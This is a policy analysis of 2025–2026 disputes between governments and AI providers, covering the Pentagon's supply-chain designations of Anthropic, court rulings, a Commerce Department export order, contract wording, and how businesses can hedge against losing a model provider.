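| Case | Who imposed the limit | Lever | Notice | Who lost access | Reversed? | Who replaced the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google | Let the contract end | Nine months | The Pentagon's drone-footage programme | No | Palantir, for much of the work |
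| Unit 8200, September 2025 | Microsoft | Disabled services over a breach of terms | About a week | One Israeli intelligence unit | No | Reportedly Amazon |
| Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Anthropic | New terms of sale | A day at most | Companies controlled from China and other unsupported places | No | Qwen and other Chinese models, though many users kept Claude |
| Federal agencies, February 2026 | President Trump | Order posted on social media | None, but six months for some agencies | Agencies that used Claude | Yes, Judge Lin blocked it in March | ChatGPT and Gemini were already available |
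| The Pentagon, March 2026 | Defense Secretary Hegseth | Two supply chain designations | A three-day ultimatum, then 180 days for removal | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | One of the two | OpenAI, Google, xAI and others |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Export-control directive | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Foreigners under the order, everyone in practice | Yes, after 18 days | Older or rival models, for most tasks |
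| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Federal officials | A request | Before the launch | The public, for about two weeks | Yes | Nobody |

A provider can seemingly hurt a customer by leaving only for about as long as it keeps its technical lead. Most customers who lost a provider, including the Pentagon and apparently Unit 8200, carried on without it. The exceptions were customers who wanted the best model available. Foreign security teams had no equal substitute for Mythos 5, and engineers at Chinese companies went to some trouble to keep using Claude.

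The length of notice depended more on the reason for the limit than on whether a government or a company imposed it. Google no longer wanted the work and gave nine months' notice. Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Anthropic all claimed to be dealing with a danger and gave a day or less. Hegseth was an exception, since he declared an urgent risk but allowed half a year to remove it.

The limits also tended to affect more people than the stated reason required. Lutnick's order was about foreigners, but Americans lost Fable 5 too. Anthropic's ownership rule shut out Chinese-owned companies that had never copied a model or worked for an army. Microsoft was more careful and disabled services for only one unit.

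Governments have reversed more of their limits than providers have. A company that stops selling can usually wait out the criticism, while a government's order can be challenged in court or used as leverage in negotiations, as the June order was. Google is a partial exception because it never renewed its Maven contract but later dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

These cases can influence later ones as binding law, as contract wording that others can copy, or as practices that don't need a court's approval.

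### Binding law

Only the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has produced important rulings. The D.C. Circuit's September decision governs every exclusion under Section 4713, wherever the company is based, unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. A supplier's good intentions are no defence, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as the majority wrote in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also let Hegseth make "a clean break" rather than examine each contractor's use of Claude.

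Judge Lin's ruling binds the agencies she ruled against, but other trial judges can disagree with it. It carries more weight than most trial court rulings because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusion about the narrower definition in Section 3252. No court has upheld the use of Section 3252 against a supplier that openly refuses a contract term.

The two courts also agree that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the exclusion harmed the company enough to count as retaliation if its speech had been the cause. Anthropic lost because the court was not persuaded that it was. The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for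 judging whether an official acted lawfully. A company that has also refused a contract term will therefore find it hard to prove retaliation in the D.C. Circuit.

The June order has set no legal precedent, since no court is known to have ruled on whether Lutnick could issue it. OpenAI never challenged the request to hold back GPT-5.6. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic relied on their contracts and on a seller's ordinary freedom to stop selling, so their withdrawals set no legal precedent either.

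### Contract wording that others copy

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (April 2026) treated the Pentagon dispute as a question of authority and expected new procurement rules to resolve it "structurally rather than case by case". That has happened only in part. The Pentagon extended "any lawful use" from Hegseth's January memorandum to its dealings with all its AI suppliers, and by May eight companies had agreed to "lawful operational use". But GSA put similar wording into its March draft for civilian agencies and removed it in June. GSA had asked for public comments and contractors objected, while the Pentagon was negotiating privately with a few large companies that wanted the work.

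Other providers that want some limits can use OpenAI's amendment of 2 March as a model and ask for the same wording on surveillance, though that wording is weaker than the ban Anthropic wanted.

Governments may prefer to copy Israel's Nimbus contracts, which reportedly make it difficult for Amazon or Google to cancel. Defence ministries have reason to want such a clause after Microsoft disabled Unit 8200's storage. Anthropic's ownership rule is easier to copy, since a provider can add it to its standard terms without negotiating.

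### Practice that needs no court

Lutnick's letter led to two models being switched off worldwide in less than five hours. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a request that had no legal force. The companies and the next commerce secretary know that another such letter will probably work, whatever a court might have said about this one.

Hegseth's social media post ordering military contractors to end all business with Anthropic had no statutory basis, but it still had effects in the month before Lin blocked it. Several law firms warned clients how far the order might reach and suggested that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, according to evidence cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A contractor that depends on one large customer is unlikely to risk losing it by testing whether such an order is valid.

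The Pentagon's removal of Claude will make its next threat to replace a supplier more credible. In February, it was uncertain whether the military could do without a model built into its targeting software. By October it had done so, at a cost it has not disclosed.

Google's exit from Maven showed employees that they could push a company out of a military contract. That precedent is much weaker since Google's managers ignored a similar letter in April 2026. Microsoft's case may set a more lasting one. It showed that a provider can enforce its terms against an intelligence service using its own business records, without opening the customer's files, if someone tells it where to look.

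### What an agency can do to a provider that refuses its terms

As of December 2026, a US agency can do the following.

- **Buy from someone else.** It can decline to sign, or end an existing contract by lawful means. Anthropic has never disputed this.
- **Insist on its own wording.** The Pentagon can require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. For civilian agencies, GSA's clause overrides conflicting company terms and lets the government suspend a model at any time.
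- **Exclude the provider under Section 4713.** The agency must find that nothing milder would work, and the exclusion can cover subcontractors. Contractors generally have to look for the excluded product in their federal work, report it within three business days and plan how to reduce the risk, according to Mayer Brown (2026).
- **Act first and listen later.** If the agency cites an urgent security need, it can tell the company afterwards and then consider its objections.

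The power to skip advance notice is broader than it sounds. The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake in skipping it did Anthropic no harm, because the company later sent its objections and Hegseth rejected them on 3 June. But Anthropic was asking Hegseth to reverse his own decision, three months into the product's removal. If his refusal is enough to show that an earlier hearing would have been useless, an agency has little reason to hold one.

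Both courts agree that an agency may not exclude a company because of its public advocacy. The Pentagon also cannot forbid contractors to use Claude in business unrelated to the government. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explained in March that even a formal exclusion order under the 2018 law leaves contractors free to do that. Lin also held that the Pentagon cannot use Section 3252 against a supplier for openly refusing a term, and that agencies cannot carry out Trump's order against Anthropic. A higher court could still reverse her on those two points.

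Several larger powers remain untested. Lin did not rule out every government-wide ban by a president, so one with a better reason and a fairer procedure might survive in court. The 2018 law also allows exclusions across the whole government, but by July the government had used it against Anthropic only for Pentagon contracts. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no judge has considered whether the government can use that law to force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions.

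It is also unclear whether a trained refusal would be enough for an exclusion if the provider had accepted every contract term. The D.C. Circuit's case involved both a refusal and a contract dispute. But the majority, CCIA noted, read "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", which describes what any model does when it turns down a request. A provider that signed an "all lawful uses" term could therefore still fit the definition.

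### What a rehearing could change

Anthropic said in its petition of 13 October that the panel gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would stay in force for the time being.

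The biggest change would come if the full court adopted Judge Henderson's dissent. She read Section 4713 as covering deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Under that reading, an agency that disliked a provider's terms could still refuse to buy, but it could no longer use this law to keep the provider out of its contractors' work. The Pentagon would have to find another way to write that ban into its contracts, which it may well be able to do.

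The petition also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. If the full court agreed only with that argument, the ruling would help Anthropic much less, because the Pentagon could send a proper notice, wait for the reply and exclude the company again. A ruling that Hegseth had retaliated against speech would free Anthropic but leave the power intact for officials who don't make their motives public. Even a clear win might not be final, since the government could go to the Supreme Court.

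### Who should set limits on lawful government use

Neither court decided who should set limits on what the law lets a government do. There are four main answers, and a surveillance example is a good test of them because Congress wrote most of the relevant rules before anyone could automate this kind of work.

ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a letter from an advocacy group for AI safeguards, describes how AI could be used for surveillance. Federal law enforcement agencies may already watch public social media and obtain records of who contacted whom. A model could combine this information into a map of each person's habits, for far more people than human analysts could follow, without a wiretap or a court order. An agency could, for example, do this to everyone in one city who has posted about a protest.

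**The executive.** Hegseth, Under Secretary Michael and the America First Policy Institute would leave the decision to the government of the day. The institute told the D.C. Circuit that private companies should not be able to "dictate the terms of war" (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Its best argument is that officials can lose their jobs over an abusive programme or an attack they failed to prevent, and have to rely on their tools in the meantime. In the protest example, the agency may have good evidence that someone in the crowd is planning violence but be unable to share that evidence with a software supplier.

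But voters can only punish actions they find out about. ARI adds that, in practice, the current administration's lawyers decide what "lawful" means, and that their interpretations tend to expand. It cites surveillance and targeted killings under President Obama, which went on for years before judges seriously reviewed them. Thayer, writing for the institute, accepts that national security cannot become "a phrase that ends judicial review", but this does little for the people in the example, because judges cannot enforce a limit that isn't in the law.

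Anthropic, the provider, claims the right to keep two restrictions, and many employees of OpenAI and Google supported it. Its backers in court can oppose punishing a company without believing that companies should set surveillance policy. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), for example, came from a coalition that included the libertarian Cato Institute.

The argument for the provider is that it knows what a model can do, and where it fails, before legislators do, and that it can act at once. ARI points out that slow bureaucracies used to give courts and Congress time to stop a doubtful policy, whereas an agency with AI can carry one out in days. The agency could finish the protest maps before a judge hears about them.

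*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but objects that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". The same goes for surveillance, and Google's abandoned promise shows how quickly a company can change its mind. Technical knowledge is also less relevant to surveillance than to weapons. Anthropic can credibly say that Claude is too unreliable to fire a missile, but a model would probably be quite good at mapping protesters. Refusing to help with that is a moral and political judgment. Engineers have the right to decline the work, but they have no special authority to make that judgment for everyone else.

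**The legislature.** *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* argues that such questions should stay open for public deliberation, and Senator Warren tried to involve Congress by demanding the Pentagon's contracts. Anthropic's complaint that surveillance law is out of date also suggests a need for new legislation. A statute could require a court order before an agency compiles a profile of a person from bulk data. It would apply whichever model the agency used, including an open-weight model with no provider to object, and it would remain in force after a change of president or chief executive.

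Congress usually acts late, and often knows too little to act at all. Warren was still asking for the text of the Pentagon's agreements two months after they were announced. Enforcement is a problem even where rules exist, as the ACLU and CDT argued in their brief. A defender of the Pentagon could say that a supplier who forbids what Congress has not forbidden is taking over Congress's job. That is a serious objection, but it assumes that Congress considered the question. Nobody in Congress voted to permit mass profiling by machine back when such profiling would have required thousands of analysts.

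One answer to these disputes is to leave them to the market, with the government buying from another provider. The government and the original provider can then part ways without resolving their disagreement. Both sides have used this answer when it suited them. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth could have bought from one of them. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that armed forces should design their systems so that they can replace any model, because a provider's policies can otherwise restrict what the state can do.

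The market does nothing for the protesters, though, because the agency can move to the next vendor, or run an open-weight model itself, and draw the same maps. Companies competing for the contract have a strong incentive to drop their limits. The market also works only if a provider that refuses loses only the sale. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

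Congress has the best claim to decide the protest case, since only a general rule would protect the people being profiled from every agency and every model. But Congress has to learn about a problem before it can act, and a provider's public refusal is one of the few ways it finds out. Much of what is known about the Pentagon's contract terms came out because Anthropic would not sign them. This is a good reason to protect providers' freedom to refuse, even for someone who would never let them write surveillance policy. A refusal does the government little harm when other vendors are nearly as good. The harm is greater, and Hegseth's argument is much harder to answer, when one model is well ahead or when a public refusal would expose a secret operation.

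## What a dispute does to businesses that depend on one provider

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, even with other vendors available and a budget to pay them. A business that depends on one provider may have only one product and a few months of cash. It usually has no say in the dispute, because the government and the provider are arguing over terms it didn't propose. How a dispute affects a business depends mainly on what the business sells and to whom.

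| Position | How a dispute arrives | What the business has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor selling to the government | A new contract clause or a letter from the contracting officer | Find the model in its own work and remove it |
| Integrator with the model inside its product | Some customers may no longer buy the product | Rebuild the product around another model |
| Foreign customer | The model stops working | Switch at once or wait |
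| Rival provider | Officials ask it to fill the gap, or treat its models the same way | Accept the government's terms or risk a dispute of its own |

### Contractors and their suppliers

The clause that puts Section 4713 into contracts covers anything a company uses in performing the work, including the tools it uses to make its product, so it can affect contractors that never sold Claude. The Industry Trade Associations told the D.C. Circuit in April that their members had to ask whether Claude was "touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract".

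Some members use Claude to write code, and others use it to find flaws in their software or to test products for the security certificates that government work requires. Once programmers have merged Claude's code into a larger program, they cannot cleanly remove it and often cannot tell which lines Claude wrote. Amodei's narrower reading of the ban would have spared many of these companies, but a contractor that relied on it risked losing its contract if Anthropic's lawyers were wrong.

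Suppose a company sells the Navy software for scheduling ship repairs. It licenses one component from a supplier, which pays another company to test each release, and the tester uses Claude. The Navy's contractor has never dealt with Anthropic and cannot see the tester's tools. It can only ask its supplier whether Claude is used, and the supplier has to ask the tester. If the tester says yes, somebody has to decide whether testing a component counts as performing the Navy's contract. If the tester doesn't answer, the contractor must either refuse to certify that it complies or certify something it cannot check.

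The Pentagon's March memorandum gave contractors 180 days to certify in writing, but the trade associations said contracting officers were asking for answers within days or weeks. The memorandum prohibited the waivers that procurement rules normally allow and permitted only temporary exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". To get an exemption, the Pentagon office that wanted the product had to show that no alternative existed, so a small supplier depended on that office to make the case.

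The associations estimated that some members would need at least six months to replace Claude, and said many had found no good substitute for certain tasks. The estimate deserves some caution because the associations were supporting Anthropic in court, named no company and gave no dollar figures. But the Pentagon's own figure of seven months makes it plausible.

### When the model is inside another company's product

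An integrator has more to rebuild, because it has usually designed its prompts, tests and error handling around one model's behaviour. If it also sells to banks or hospitals, it may have to maintain two versions of its product, one with Claude and one without, since the ban covers only government work. The Industry Trade Associations warned that companies might have to rebuild mature products on short deadlines and then confirm that the new versions still met contract requirements.

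Integrators can also spread a dispute to agencies that have no part in it. Anthropic told the California court that one partner had replaced Claude with another model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon's designation did not cover that agency, although Trump's order to all agencies did until Judge Lin blocked it. A court victory does not automatically win back a customer like this, because the partner would have to pay to switch again.

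On 27 February, Hegseth posted that military contractors must cut all ties with Anthropic, which could have spread the dispute much further through the company's suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the military. They also resell Claude and supply the computers it runs on. Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). If all three had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic could have had too few computers to run Claude, and even a bakery chain with no government work could have lost access to it.

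Anthropic included a section for customers in its reply to Hegseth, and Amodei repeated on 5 March that "the vast majority" of them were unaffected. He was probably right about the law. But in late April, a month after Lin blocked the post, the trade associations were still asking whether a cloud company could host Claude for customers with no connection to the government. They did not know whether the wider ban would come back in another form.

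### Foreign customers and rival providers

A foreign customer may get no warning. The users who lost Fable 5 in June had no Pentagon contract and received no letter from a contracting officer. Customers who bought the model through a cloud company also lost access, because Anthropic took it offline everywhere.

Many of the businesses affected may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. A Dutch accounting firm, for instance, might have used an Irish company's invoicing software, which sent each document to Fable 5. The firm would have found out when the software stopped reading invoices. The Irish company could have switched to an older Claude model within hours if it had already tested one. Neither company could restore access to Fable 5, which depended on talks between Anthropic and officials in Washington.

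Rival providers gain customers from a dispute, as OpenAI, Google and xAI did at the Pentagon, but it can also hurt them. Four days after the June order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that this style of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might now hesitate over its next model. Ten days later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Fortune also raised the possibility that foreign customers would turn to suppliers in their own countries. All American providers would lose those customers, including providers that have no dispute with the government.

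### Hold-up and weaponized interdependence

A company that builds around another company can lose bargaining power, a problem economists call "hold-up". Before it commits, it can choose between suppliers. Afterwards, part of its investment has value only with the supplier it chose, and that supplier can demand worse terms. If an integrator would need $2 million to rebuild its product for a rival model, it will accept almost $2 million in extra costs before it leaves.

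Both sides of the Pentagon dispute could have seen themselves as the victim of a hold-up. Anthropic had spent 18 months on a security clearance and trained special models for national-security customers, and then the Pentagon asked for new terms. The Pentagon had built Claude into its targeting software and then had to bargain with a supplier it could not quickly replace. Anthropic has the better claim on this point, since the two restrictions had been in its terms all along.

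In the commercial market, the provider may be more exposed than its customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that customers can leave at any time while Anthropic still has to pay for its computers. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, drawing on a Reuters report about Anthropic's draft prospectus, put the company's spending commitments at $518 billion or more over ten years, 80% of which it cannot cancel. Two customers each provided about 12% of its revenue in 2025, and many other large customers have no long-term contract. Some investors guess that the two are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, programming tools that also offer rival models, but nobody has confirmed this.

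The Commerce Department wanted nothing from the users of Fable 5, so their position differs from hold-up, in which a partner wants a concession. It is closer to what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can use it against everyone who relies on it. The government can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure.

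Lutnick's letter turned Anthropic into a chokepoint, and the company's later promise to report malicious activity also gives officials a small part of the panopticon. The theory does not fit perfectly, because Lutnick is not known to have wanted anything from foreign governments, and Americans lost Fable 5 too. A chokepoint is also powerful only when people have no substitute, and most Fable 5 users had one. But a foreign buyer deciding whether to depend on an American model may care more about how easily Washington cut off access than about why.

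A business that depends on one AI provider can limit hold-up with a contract that fixes prices or guarantees that a model will stay available, but no contract with Anthropic binds the Commerce Department.

### Predictions in court and results since

Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted it with questions or concerns after the February posts, and that it feared losing between 50 and 100 percent of its defence-related revenue. The first figure doesn't show how many customers left. The second is a forecast Anthropic made while seeking an injunction, which required it to show harm that money could not easily repair later, so it had every reason to describe the worst plausible outcome. In August, the court still listed among the undisputed facts that the government's measures threatened to cripple the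 company.

By then, Anthropic was growing fast. Its revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). About $11.5 billion of that came in the second quarter, even though Fable 5 was offline for the quarter's last two and a half weeks.

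This does not show that the forecast was wrong. Lin blocked most of the measures on 26 March, so the losses Anthropic feared had only a month to develop. Defence work was also a small part of its business. The July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 averaged more than that per day. It could have lost that agreement and much other defence work without visibly affecting its total revenue.

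Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but the company returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Some customers may have moved part of their work elsewhere after the June cut-off, but the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed the slowdown mostly on the quality of the models. He wrote that users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentioned data retention problems with Fable and a possible summer lull, but not the disputes with the government.

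### What Anthropic told investors

A company must disclose the main risks to its business before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic did so in a draft prospectus that Reuters saw around the start of October, then in a public filing on 26 October. In the draft, the company said it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also described the June shutdown and warned that similar actions could follow.

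Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, noted that Anthropic also told investors its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

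Lawyers list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus because investors can sue over an omitted one. The phrase "may experience" is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had lost much. But Anthropic's incentives had changed since March, when it gained in court by making the harm look large. As a company selling shares, it had reason to make the harm look small, though it could get into legal trouble for hiding it. The prospectus fits a moderate reading, in which the disputes cost Anthropic some sales and made some customers more cautious without holding back the business as a whole.

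Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Customers therefore should not assume that Anthropic will protect its sales by giving in to the next government demand.

McEachran (2026) used Anthropic's prospectus to illustrate the risks of relying on a single vendor in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, written before the flotation planned for November. A business built on Claude cannot spread its risk over many companies as a shareholder can. Anthropic's financial results also exclude what its customers spent on rebuilding their products.

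### What each hedge protects against

The easiest protection for a customer to request is a better contract, with notice before a provider withdraws a model, a refund of prepaid fees, or a right to cancel if the government excludes the provider. A notice period would have helped the Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic cut off with a day's warning at most. It would not have helped in June, when the provider learned of the order only 90 minutes beforehand. A refund is also small compared with the loss when a product stops working. Small customers will rarely get even these terms, for the same reason that resellers to civilian agencies struggle to negotiate with large providers.

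Many of Anthropic's large customers can leave at any time. That protects them against a price rise, but it helps little in a sudden cut-off unless they have another provider they can switch to.

Buying Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft helps if the customer's own account with Anthropic has a problem. It doesn't protect against a government order that names the model, because the reseller has to obey the order too. The main advantage is that the same cloud company also sells other providers' models, so the customer may be able to switch without a new contract, and perhaps without a new security review.

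In June, the easiest fallback was an older model from the same provider. Lutnick's order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a customer that had kept its product working with Opus 4.8 lost little except some quality. An older model doesn't help a defence contractor, because the designation covers all of Anthropic's products.

A company can protect itself against a dispute by having a second provider's model ready to use. Connecting the model is usually quick, but testing whether it does the job takes much longer. The company has to run its own past cases through the new model, check the answers and rewrite any prompts that work only with the first. It has to repeat some of this whenever either provider replaces a model, which can happen several times a year. Cursor and GitHub Copilot do this work anyway, because their users choose between models. Other companies can get a similar benefit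 by sending part of their everyday work to the second model.

Independent figures on how long switching takes are scarce. The Pentagon's figure of seven months and the trade associations' figure of six are for organisations that had built Claude deeply into their systems. A company that uses a model only to summarise emails could probably switch in days. Using a second provider also carries a risk for government contractors that other customers don't face. Officials could designate that provider too, and the contractor would then have to trace two models through its own work and its suppliers' work.

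An open-weight model on a company's own machines keeps running whatever happens to hosted models. But open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, the company has to run the model itself, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which may rule them out for defence work.

### When a standby model is worth the money

The numbers in this example are invented. A company would lose $8 million if its provider cut it off and it had no replacement. With a tested standby model from another provider, it would lose $1 million. The standby costs $0.6 million a year to maintain, whether or not the company needs it.

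If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, the expected yearly cost is 8*p* million dollars without the standby and 0.6 + *p* million dollars with it. The standby lowers the expected cost when 7*p* is more than 0.6, or when *p* is above about 8.6%.

If the chance is 5%, the company's expected cost is $0.65 million a year with the standby and $0.4 million without it. At 15%, the figures are $0.75 million and $1.2 million. A company that could not survive an $8 million loss might sensibly buy the standby even at 5%, just as people pay more for home insurance than their expected losses.

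This calculation assumes that the standby is available when the company needs it. But one order could cut off both providers. Let *q* be the chance that the second is cut off when the first is. If both are cut off, the company loses the full $8 million. The standby saves $7 million only when the first provider alone is cut off, so it is worth its cost when 7*p*(1 − *q*) is more than 0.6.

| Chance that a cut-off also hits the standby (*q*) | Yearly chance of a cut-off above which the standby pays |
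|---|---|
| 0% | 8.6% |
| 25% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 17.1% |
| 80% | 42.9% |
| 100% | Never |

An open-weight standby may then be the better choice, even if it does the work less well. Suppose it also costs $0.6 million a year but leaves the company with a loss of $3 million in a cut-off. It saves $5 million per cut-off, so it pays for itself when *p* is above 12%. The closed standby saves an average of 7(1 − *q*) million dollars per cut-off, which is less than $5 million when *q* is above 2/7, or about 29%.

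No order so far has taken two providers' existing models away from the same customers. The supply chain designation named one company, so a Pentagon contractor in March had a good backup in a model from OpenAI or Google. A foreign customer with two American providers has more reason to worry, because the Commerce Department could just as easily send letters to both. Within two weeks of the order against Anthropic, officials were also concerned enough about an OpenAI model to ask for a delay.

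The published export rule that Mayer Brown suggested would give companies more time to prepare. It would also raise *q* for foreign customers, because it could cover several American providers at once. A bank in Brussels might therefore choose a weaker model that it can run itself, while a defence contractor in Virginia is probably better off with a second American provider.

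## Whether such disputes will recur

Whether the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic will happen again depends on three kinds of event: public refusals, penalties and access orders. In a public refusal, a provider openly declines a term that a government requires, or stops serving a government because of how it uses the product. A penalty is anything the government does to the provider beyond taking its business elsewhere. Penalties are easier to define by effect than by motive, because the courts disagree about why Hegseth excluded Anthropic. In an access order, a government makes a provider withhold a model from people who would otherwise have had it.

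These events can happen separately. Google withdrew from Project Maven in 2018, and the Pentagon simply replaced it. Lutnick's order in June 2026 removed two models even though no contract term was in dispute. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is a borderline case because officials only requested it. It belongs with the access orders if OpenAI could not safely have refused.

### Why contracts for AI leave gaps

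Suppose a coast guard buys a model for "translation and analysis of maritime communications". A year later, the provider releases a version that can recognise one speaker's voice across thousands of recordings. Officers use it to list everyone who has ever radioed a suspected smuggler's boat. The coast guard considers this use to be analysis, but the provider, which thought it was selling a translator, considers it surveillance. Neither side was careless or dishonest when they signed, because the model could not do this at the time.

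Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover every situation that could arise. More detailed drafting helps a little, but the parties can't list uses they haven't thought of, so the main issue is who decides whether an unlisted use is allowed. Anthropic's usage policy leaves that decision to the provider, while an "all lawful uses" term leaves it to the government.

Most purchase contracts have small gaps like this. An army that buys a truck knows roughly what the truck will do in five years. But a general-purpose model gains abilities with each release, so each year the contract covers less of what the customer might want from the model.

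An "all lawful uses" term does not prevent every dispute either. In the example, it would permit the voice search, but the model might still refuse to do it. The parties would then be arguing about performance. GSA's abandoned ban on refusals and the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in a draft of OpenAI's Pentagon contract were both attempts to settle that question in advance. The next major dispute could easily be over how often a model refuses, even if the government and the provider agree on every permitted use.

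### Why disagreements will probably continue

The rules change more slowly than the models. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that the framework is not due until June 2027 and the assessments not until January 2028. By then, providers will have released several more generations of models. The requirement also covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, so a very capable model used by a small intelligence team could be exempt.

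The rules that contracts refer to are also changing. On 5 June, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and required him to review it every year. OpenAI's weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, so each revision could reopen the question of what the company agreed to.

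Governments also depend on few suppliers. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, Claude was the only frontier model approved for classified networks at the time of the dispute. Tech Policy Press's *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* argues that licensing Palantir's Maven and similar systems discourages the military from developing its own infrastructure and expertise. In July, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude, Chatham House wrote that Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If so, the agency, which is part of the Pentagon, needed Anthropic's best model enough to use it despite the dispute.

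Governments and AI providers will probably keep disagreeing, but there is less reason to expect public disputes, because companies with incomplete contracts mostly settle their differences in private.

### Why 2026 may have been unusual

The government now has other suppliers, so a refusal by one provider will probably stop very little. The Pentagon signed up eight companies in May, and Memorandum 11 ordered defence and intelligence agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt models "from multiple vendors". The government also has less reason to penalise a provider that refuses, because it can buy from a competitor the same week. A company may still refuse for the sake of its staff or its reputation. Anthropic refused in February even though it knew it had rivals.

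Punishment also deters companies from refusing. Chatham House noted that Anthropic was the first American company to receive a supply chain risk designation. The D.C. Circuit has since upheld one of the company's two designations, and any general counsel advising a refusal has to mention this risk. How much it deters depends on the company. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the designation, so a provider with little defence business might decide it could survive one, but a company that depends on federal contracts could not take that risk.

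Standard clauses should also prevent some disputes by revealing disagreements before a contract is signed. A provider that sees "any lawful use" in the tender can decline to bid rather than face an ultimatum later. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic came at a bad time, because the Pentagon demanded the term after it had built Claude into its systems. That should be rarer now, though a standard clause doesn't address capabilities that appear after signing.

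The quarrel between Michael and Amodei had become personal, and different negotiators might have signed their last draft. But the two sides also had political differences. Chatham House reported that in June Anthropic renewed its call for a global pause in AI development, an idea the administration could not accept.

The personalities involved explain the penalty better than they explain the refusal or the access order. Google's and Microsoft's withdrawals involved other people and, in Microsoft's case, another country. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 even though they were on good terms with the company. Calmer Pentagon officials might have dropped Claude without the posts, the military contractors' boycott of Anthropic or the threat to compel supply, but they would probably still have wanted the contract term.

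### Agreement or silence

Public disputes could become less common because providers and governments agreed more often or because providers kept more disagreements private, and an outsider counting headlines could not tell which. Suppose that agencies and providers disagree about 20 uses of AI in one year, and a quarter of those disagreements, or five, become public. The next year, only one does. There may have been just four disagreements, with providers as willing to speak up as before, or there may have been 20 again, with providers keeping quiet about 19 of them.

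An absence of public disputes can have innocent causes. A provider and an agency may find wording that satisfies both, or the agency may drop a use after an engineer explains that the model is bad at it. Private talks are often the best way to settle such matters, particularly when the use is secret.

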